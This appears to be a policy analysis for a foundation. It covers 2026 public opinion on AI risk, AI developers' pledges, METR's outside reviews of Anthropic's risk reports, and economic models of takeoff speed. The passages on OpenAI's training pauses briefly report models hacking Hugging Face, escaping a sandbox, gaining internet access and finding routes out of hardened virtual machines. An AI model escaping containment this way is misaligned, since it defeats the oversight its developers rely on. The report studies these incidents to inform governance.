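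A large shift in opinion is harder to interpret without a control group. At a Harvard talk on existential risk from AI, the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded development of advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of those who answered afterwards called the risk a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found the largest shifts among people who had known least about the subject, which suggests that they learned something. But the audience had chosen to attend, and their initial estimate was already very high. The general public would probably react less, and the persuasion experiments suggest that much of the change would fade.

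### What canvassers prepared for

The San Francisco race between Scott Wiener and Connie Chan offers some evidence beyond surveys. *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) reports that earlier in the year, campaign workers knocking on voters' doors might have heard only general questions about their candidate's position on AI. After a public statement by an Anthropic researcher on 8 September set off alarm about AI companies "gambling with our lives", they began preparing for different conversations. Their preparation is evidence of what campaign staff expected voters to ask, rather than what voters did ask.

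Even so, the change took less than two weeks, while Gallup's technology category stayed at or below 1% nationally through September. San Francisco isn't representative of the country, because many AI companies are based there and one candidate had written two of the best-known AI bills. But the case shows that one event can make AI an issue in a particular race faster than most campaigns could.

The congressional race between Scott Wiener and Connie Chan couldn't test whether voters would keep supporting a candidate who wanted AI rules if the opponent argued against those rules, because both candidates supported regulation. *Two progressives, one congressional seat* (Miller, 2026) describes them clashing over who would regulate AI most aggressively. *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chan questioned Wiener's independence because an AI-backed group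 had spent millions supporting him.

### Before a campaign and during one

Before it spends anything on a campaign, the foundation could use a survey to learn which side people take after reading a balanced description of its bill, which provisions they like, and how they rank the issue against others. It could also show randomly chosen respondents the opponents' arguments, such as the danger to startups or the competition with China, to see which reduces support the most. If one argument cut support below half, the foundation could redraft the bill before any opponent had seen it.

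A survey can't reproduce organized opposition, though. Respondents read each argument once, with no particular source. In a campaign they may hear the same argument for months, from politicians they trust and in advertisements that the other side can afford to repeat. Since the effect of a single message fades quickly, repetition probably matters a great deal.

The parties' positions could matter even more. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's September poll the gap was 22 points. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump has pushed back against slowing AI development, and some Republicans may be following him. The two pollsters asked different questions, so this is only weak evidence of a shift. Many Americans have no party to follow on AI yet. Pew Research Center (2026) reports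 that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy in July, and 39% told AP-NORC that they trusted neither to handle it well. Their support for regulation might not last if one party made opposition to it part of its identity.

The foundation could study this by polling the same people before, during and after a fight over a bill, both in that state and in a similar state with no such fight. If support fell only where opponents had campaigned, the foundation could estimate how much their campaign had reduced support.

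## How AI developers respond to requests, criticism and rules

If few people will vote against a legislator over AI, the foundation may get further by pressing the companies. Companies often respond to outsiders, but mostly in ways that require little of them. They issue statements and publish policies, sometimes give outsiders access to their data, and occasionally hold back a product.

The more a company gives up by responding, the more the foundation can learn from the response. Suppose a company that takes outside concerns seriously has a 90% chance of signing a safety pledge, and a company that ignores them has a 70% chance, because signing brings good publicity. If the foundation starts out thinking both kinds of company are equally likely, a signature raises the probability that the company takes concerns seriously from 50% to only 56%. Suppose also that the first kind of company has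 a 20% chance of delaying an important product in a given year, and the second kind has a 2% chance. A delay would raise the probability from 50% to 91%. These percentages are invented, but a delay would be much stronger evidence than a signature under most reasonable guesses.

### Pledges and policies

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers someone would need to run a stolen model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average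 was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

Because the rubric covers only disclosures, a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores the same as a company with no security. The audit also has no matching scores from before the pledge, so OpenAI might have earned much of its 83% without signing. The audit is therefore better evidence of which companies are open than of what the White House pledge changed.

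The promise that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 was easier to check. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have reached only 52%. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, had published ratings of five large developers that July:

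| Developer | SaferAI rating, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| Meta | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| xAI | 18% |

Most of the frameworks did not specify a capability level at which the company would stop development. The low scores are partly due to demanding criteria, which come from industries with decades of accident records. But they suggest that a company asked for a document by a certain date will usually produce one, and will decide for itself how much to commit to. The foundation would learn more by asking for a particular clause.

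Companies' voluntary promises to adopt safety frameworks are harder to study now that SB 53 makes frameworks compulsory for large developers, because a framework from 2026 is no longer evidence that a company kept its promise.

### An outside reviewer and Anthropic's risk reports

Giving outsiders access to internal data is riskier for a company than publishing a policy, because the outsiders may publicly disagree with the company. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

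Much of METR's criticism was about an internal survey on how Anthropic used its models. METR said the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor, and its own earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said the wider argument neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

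Anthropic responded to the reviews by revising its text. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed two versions of another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by the model, which Anthropic sent three weeks apart. In May METR again reviewed both an original and an updated text. The cause of these revisions is unusually easy to identify because METR examined the text before and after. But editing a report takes little effort, and METR's updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, kept the verdict that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

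#### The August report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the company's public position that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses that threshold when its overall progress in capabilities is, or will soon be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

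Outside review of the report was optional at first. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, could have requested a review but had not. METR's access then grew over the autumn:

- For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.
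- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, and did neither.
- For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic shared internal training metrics, scores for unreleased models and time with its researchers over eleven weeks. It could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

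Anthropic could also no longer veto a whole review, but it could withhold confidential facts. Readers of the November assessment therefore got METR's conclusions without much of the evidence behind them. One conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

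METR had also seen a private version of the August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its wording with the public one. In the public report, Anthropic described research as faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

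The public sentence accurately described Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the public report did show capabilities growing faster than linearly, so careful readers had a hint. But an outsider who took the report at face value would have thought Anthropic was clear of its own threshold until METR corrected that impression about twelve weeks later.

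Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety policy, replied on X. According to Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and argued that other labs could learn from the missing details how to go faster. Brinsa does not report any comment from him on the gap between the two versions of the August report.

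Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing, the same week as METR's assessment, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the company had already crossed it. The change from its earlier wording may reflect three more months of progress, METR's investigation, or the risk that investors could sue over a misleading filing.

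### Delays and withdrawals

In 2026, companies lost training time or sales through several of their responses, the first of them to the government. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. It also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI's compliance is poor evidence of how it would treat a letter from a foundation, because a foundation, unlike the government,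 can't force a company to withdraw its products.

OpenAI then slowed its own training twice. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave as background that an internal OpenAI model had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that there was early evidence an upcoming model might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the slowdown to a model escaping its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

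The second pause was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company rebuilt its training environment to run offline and had its strongest models attack it. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

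Anthropic delayed training without any such accident. Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for slower progress in capabilities in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and announced Anthropic's own steps on 30 November. A passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the next model, the first and usually largest stage of its training. The delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic had paused some model launches and would, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it in research to improve later ones.

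#### What the delays bought

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought the model behind this number slightly underestimated the effect. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic's next product may arrive six weeks late while its researchers keep working and lose little of the progress that would lead to dangerous capabilities. The estimate also leaves out the security work Anthropic wanted the time for, which could be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

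Lifland's figures make the 14-day wait look more important. If Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. But Anthropic can end the experiment whenever it likes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relaying Reuters, notes that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Fourteen days may be roughly as much delay as one company will accept while its rivals accept none. If so, the foundation could get more from a law than from any request.

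Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This suggests the delay cost less than it first appears, since investors who thought it expensive would have sold. The evidence is weak, though, because Amodei's essay contained other news and the shares had been listed for less than two weeks.

### Telling causes apart

To learn what a campaign can achieve, the foundation needs to know why a company acted. The reason is much clearer for some of the four costly responses than for others.

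| Response in 2026 | Reason given | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws two models, June | Commerce Department order | Little |
| OpenAI slows training, August | Hugging Face incident and a possible Critical cyber rating | Pressure from staff at AI companies |
| OpenAI pauses training, September | A model gained internet access | Amodei's public call to slow down, eight days earlier |
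| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | A higher standard, with no incident | OpenAI's pauses, METR's findings, expected laws, ordinary delays |

The June withdrawal is the clearest case. Anthropic removed the models when the government ordered it to and restored them 19 days later, which is hard to explain without the order. The case shows that a government can stop a company from selling a particular model almost immediately, but it is much weaker evidence about whether companies would obey a vaguer duty, such as taking reasonable care.

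The reason for OpenAI's September pause is nearly as clear, because the remedy matches the stated cause. OpenAI rebuilt its training environment offline, which makes sense if its model had just reached the internet, but a general call for slower progress would have given it little reason to do so. The foundation can look for the same match in other cases by checking whether a company changed the particular thing its critics asked about.

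Anthropic's delay fits several explanations equally well. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* discusses an August letter in which staff at the leading companies asked for the ability to slow development, and quotes OpenAI accepting that the world might eventually need to slow it. Anthropic's rival had since stopped training twice, METR had published its assessment, and voters had changed control of Congress. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay. If true, this rules out one cause, but a company has reasons to describe any delay as its own idea. Outsiders also can't easily check the original schedule, so a company could present an ordinary slip, such as one caused by late chips, as caution.

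Rival companies also copy one another, which makes it harder to tell what a request achieved. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits had done so, those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, since it is his case for Anthropic's existence. If he is right, though, a request to one company may change several, and a critic who asks them all at once will not be able to tell which request mattered.

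The foundation could learn more by choosing at random which developers to ask. It could pick three of six and ask each to do one specific thing that none of them does yet, such as publishing the date on which each new model first becomes available to most of their staff, which Brinsa identifies as one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment. If all three do so within six months and the other three don't, the probability of that result if the request had no effect is 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. If only two of the three do so and nobody else does, the probability is 3 in 15, or 20%, which is weak evidence that the request worked.

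With so few companies, the foundation would need to repeat the test with different requests. It could ask the first three for staff release dates and the other three for something else, such as letting reviewers publish without a veto, then swap the groups for the next pair of requests. Each company would then serve as a comparison for the others, and its general openness would affect the results less. A company that had not been asked might still copy a rival that had agreed, which would blur the result. It would help to record who moved first and to write down beforehand how long the foundation will wait before counting silence as a refusal.

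## Takeoff speed in theory: the models and the numbers they need

A test that gives companies six months to respond is useful only if the foundation will still have time to act on the result. That depends on takeoff speed. Nobody can stage a small takeoff to see how fast a real one would be, so economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models. Most of these describe a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster while the stock of computer chips stays the same.

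### Why speed matters for strategy

California took almost 20 months to get from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53, so a one-year takeoff could be over before a legislature had passed anything.

A fast takeoff could also make a law outdated soon after it passed. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that most proposals for governing AI measure it by computing power, as SB 1047 did. Rapid improvements in software would quickly make computing power a poor guide to what a model can do, so regulators would have to follow AI companies' research and test the models their staff use internally.

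Speed also affects who holds power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that a small gap in developers' technical skill could become a large gap in what their AI systems can do. If progress ran ten times as fast as now, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Rivals and regulators might be unable to catch up.

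### The basic model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard model in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. AI researchers apply it to software quality, $A$, which is how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. If $A$ doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI system. Software improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

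where $R$ is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. It is normally below 1, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of software, $R^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This stays constant only if $R^{\lambda}$ grows as fast as $A^{\beta}$, so during a period of steady progress

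$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } R}$$

This ratio, $r$, measures the returns to software research. If $r$ is 2, each doubling of research input produces two doublings of software quality. Researchers can estimate $r$ from past growth rates while humans still do most of the work.

Now suppose AI systems take over all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate of software becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if $\beta$ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month:

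| r | Length of each doubling | Time until software is about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer than the last | 20 months |
| 1.0 | Same as the last | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 87% as long as the last | 6 months |

When $r$ is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 months, at which point software quality in the model reaches infinity. In reality something would stop the growth first, such as a physical limit on how efficient software can be. When $r$ is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, so software quality never reaches infinity.

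The ratio determines whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.5, $r$ is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last and the runaway point comes after about 15 months. Takeoff can also be fast when $r$ is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would become about 30 times better in a bit under a year. They think this roughly matches how much the best AI systems have been improving each year from better software and more hardware combined, and it would happen when the systems were already as good as human researchers.

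### Estimating r from past progress

Eth and Davidson took their main estimates of $r$ from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. For image recognition, using the number of researchers in the field as the research input, the middle estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software were 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, 1.1 for linear programming and 0.8 for chess. They concluded that $r$ was probably above 1 and that a software intelligence explosion was plausible.

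These estimates rely on little data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that researchers rarely have frequent measurements of software progress. Chess engines have better records than most software because their ratings show how they improved, and chess gave the lowest of the five estimates, 0.8. But a chess engine is very different from a language model, so the better data isn't a strong reason to prefer that estimate.

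Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated $r$ for language models in two ways. One used OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They put the growth rate of software quality at 1.1 a year, which is a tripling, because these are continuous rates. OpenAI's computing power grew at 1.3 (about 3.7-fold a year) and its staff at 0.85 (about 2.3-fold). To combine the two inputs, Ho and Whitfill weighted each by its share of research spending, on the assumption that a company divides its budget sensibly. Computing power's share was about 0.67, so

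$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

That is just below the threshold. But it comes from a period when both staff and computing power were growing, and in a software intelligence explosion only the automated staff would grow. If labor can partly make up for fixed computing power, in proportion to its 0.33 share, the effective $r$ falls to about 0.32, and progress soon slows.

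Their other method counted published papers as the research input, as earlier work had done, and gave middle estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. All three estimates were very uncertain, but for language models the whole 90% range was above 1. Both measures miss some of the research behind language models. Counting language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a way of linking a network's layers that was developed in computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out the academic research that OpenAI also uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so the true $r$ may be higher than 0.96.

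The speed of software progress is also in dispute. In February 2026 an analysis by Ho for Epoch AI raised the best guess from a threefold to a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Putting those figures into the calculation above, with the other inputs unchanged, gives these results:

| Software improvement per year | r | r if research computing power is fixed |
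|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

At the new best guess, $r$ is well above 1 but still too low for an explosion on fixed chips. Software would have to improve more than 30-fold a year to pass the threshold in the last column. So for most of Ho's range, it matters a great deal whether computing power limits research.

### Can labor replace computing power?

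AI researchers think of ideas and then test them by training models, which takes chips. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips as before would each have very few for testing ideas. People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that automated researchers would choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and waste less.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If $\sigma$ is above 1, automated labor can replace computing power, and an $r$ above 1 can lead to an explosion. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, labor helps in proportion to its share, as in the last column of the table. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips eventually limits research effort. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which few people believe.

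Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure $\sigma$ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies had needed computing and researchers in fixed proportions, the share of their budgets spent on people would have grown. It did not, and this version of the analysis gave a $\sigma$ of about 2.6, meaning labor can easily replace chips.

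Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Such experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on them. This version gave a $\sigma$ of about −0.1, or effectively zero, which means that more labor is useless without more large experiments. In economic theory $\sigma$ can't be negative, but statistical error could easily account for the negative estimate.

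The same data therefore support opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second version, but both versions depend on rough guesses. For example, they had to assume that every company's ratio of research computing to final training runs matched the ratio in one press report about OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Software progress might accelerate a lot even if there is a ceiling on the speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a related measure, $\rho$ (rho), which is negative when each input limits the other. With $\rho$ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. A small error in $\rho$ can change the maximum a lot. If labor and computing power have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is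 $2^{1/|\rho|}$, which is about 1,000 times at −0.1 but only 2 times at −1.

History gives some reason to doubt strongly negative values. Computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without a shortage of either input halting progress. This evidence is weaker if researchers need large experiments, since developers kept buying enough chips to run them.

Past software progress may also have depended on growth in computing power for another reason. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed about 6 times less computing power for the same result at a small scale, and 26 times less at roughly 30 times that scale. Developers therefore gained more from the transformer by training bigger models, and the usual methods would count that gain as new software progress. Partly for this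 reason, Ho now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than before, though still possible. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate their results across five orders of magnitude.

### How fast and how far

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) turned these uncertainties into a forecast. It begins when a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability that think 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed. The forecasters then ran the model many times, each time drawing its main inputs at random from ranges they considered plausible:

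- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a middle value of 8.
- After that, $r$ lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. These figures already allow for fixed computing power.
- Software can become between a million and $10^{16}$ times more efficient before it reaches its limits, and $r$ falls as it gets closer to them.

They found about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, counting both software and hardware. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

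The dispute over $r$ matters less for the first result, more than three years of progress in one year, than for the second, more than ten. If software progress were eight times as fast for a year, with no further acceleration, developers would make eight years of software progress. The forecasters assume that software accounts for half of all AI progress, so this would equal about four years of AI progress at the recent rate. More than ten years of progress in one year would require a larger initial jump or further acceleration. A foundation that only wants to know whether to prepare for a very fast year can focus more on the initial speed-up than on $r$.

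That number is also uncertain. It comes partly from a survey of five researchers, who thought total AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast. The forecasters call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact figures. Its probabilities summarize their guesses consistently, but can't be more reliable than those guesses.

### Obstacles that r leaves out

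Two papers from summer 2026 argue that an $r$ above 1 would not be enough for singular growth, in which software quality becomes infinite in a finite time.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on generation time, the time one round of improvement takes to feed into the next. The basic model treats improvement as continuous, but a developer has to design and train a new system before it can help build its successor. However much each round adds, infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time only if their length shrinks quickly enough towards zero.

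Suppose every round doubles an AI system's ability, and the rounds take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. Infinitely many rounds would then take only 24 months in total, so the growth is singular. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. After 24 months the system has completed five rounds and is 32 times better. From then on it doubles every month, improving about 4,000-fold each year. This is ordinary exponential growth, but no legislature could keep up with it. The paper makes a similar point, that research ten times as fast would be dangerous even if it never accelerated further. It also uses $r$ for a different quantity, $1+\lambda-\beta$, which passes 1 at the same point as the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ but usually has a different value.

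In the other paper, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that the basic model allows unlimited progress in an afternoon with enough researchers. In practice, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million researchers need ways to avoid repeating each other's work. The number who can usefully work at once depends on their tools for coordinating. If those tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual conclusion holds. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may come later, and if they improve slowly enough, automation could make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an $r$ below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an $r$ above 1 no longer guarantees one.

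### A threshold for today's AI systems

Most of these models begin once AI has automated all research. Cunningham and colleagues, who first published their model in July 2026, instead ask whether current AI systems improve themselves enough to sustain an acceleration without more chips or staff. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

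Suppose that an AI system scoring one point higher on the index raises a company's research effort by a fraction $x$. Cunningham and colleagues take $r$ to be about 1, since both software quality and research input have roughly tripled each year, so software quality also rises by $x$. From past models they estimate that this adds $6.5x$ points to the index. The loop sustains itself if this gain is larger than the original one point, so $x$ has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

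Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear effect on productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so they conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself.

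Their conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because 9% is an average. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 20% and the last eight had produced the rest of the gain, the recent gain would be 15% a point, exactly at the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. If software has improved tenfold a year, as Ho thinks, while research input only tripled, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. Two other considerations support their conclusion. Research input may have grown faster than threefold recently, and an engineer who writes code four times as fast does not make a company's whole research effort four times as large.

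In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the step from more capable AI to faster software improvements the least certain.

Their model also allows for a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code more efficient, but not at messier work. Software companies and mathematicians might then see a takeoff while most of the economy changed slowly, and a legislator watching employment figures could miss it.

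### Numbers the models can't supply

People who once disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was plausible can now say which quantity they disagree about, and someone could measure most of these quantities:

| Quantity | Best estimate so far | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | 10-fold a year, perhaps 2 to 50 | Training data on models released since 2024 |
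| Growth of research input | About 3-fold a year | Companies' spending on staff, experiments and AI used in research |
| How far labor can replace chips | $\sigma$ of 2.6 or about 0 | Trials that give research teams different computing budgets at random |
| Research effort gained per index point | About 9% | Trials that compare newer models with older ones on real research |
| Shortest possible generation time | None | Companies' reports of how long each training stage takes |
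| How many AI researchers can work at once | None | Larger and larger teams of AI agents working on the same problem for a fixed period |

Ho and Whitfill proposed the trials with random computing budgets because they thought economists had already learned most of what they could from existing data. They also want researchers to test whether improvements found in small experiments still work in large ones, and to separate the gains due to better training data from those due to better algorithms. They admit that a test at the largest scale needs as much computing power as a leading model, which only a few companies have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper first step, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

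*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that returns measured over a limited period, however well, cannot confirm or exclude singular growth, because stronger returns later can make up for weak ones now, and weaker returns later can offset strong ones now. It recommends tracking how the returns are changing and how far companies could shorten the generation time.

Data that AI companies already hold, including their research spending, the length of their training runs and the computing power they use for experiments, would therefore help the foundation more than further modelling. The foundation could ask companies to publish these figures, or support a law requiring them to. It could decide to do either without an exact value of $r$, since an initial eightfold speed-up would leave legislators very little time whether $r$ is 0.8 or 1.2.

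## Takeoff speed in practice: measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders see some of the figures these models need. METR, the nonprofit that also reviewed the company's risk reports, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Nobody had come closer to measuring takeoff speed, but readers have to take much of the evidence on trust.

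### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October to hold about fifteen interviews and review internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyze data. It did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

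Most of the team judged that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them. News reports tended to omit "well-specified". For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

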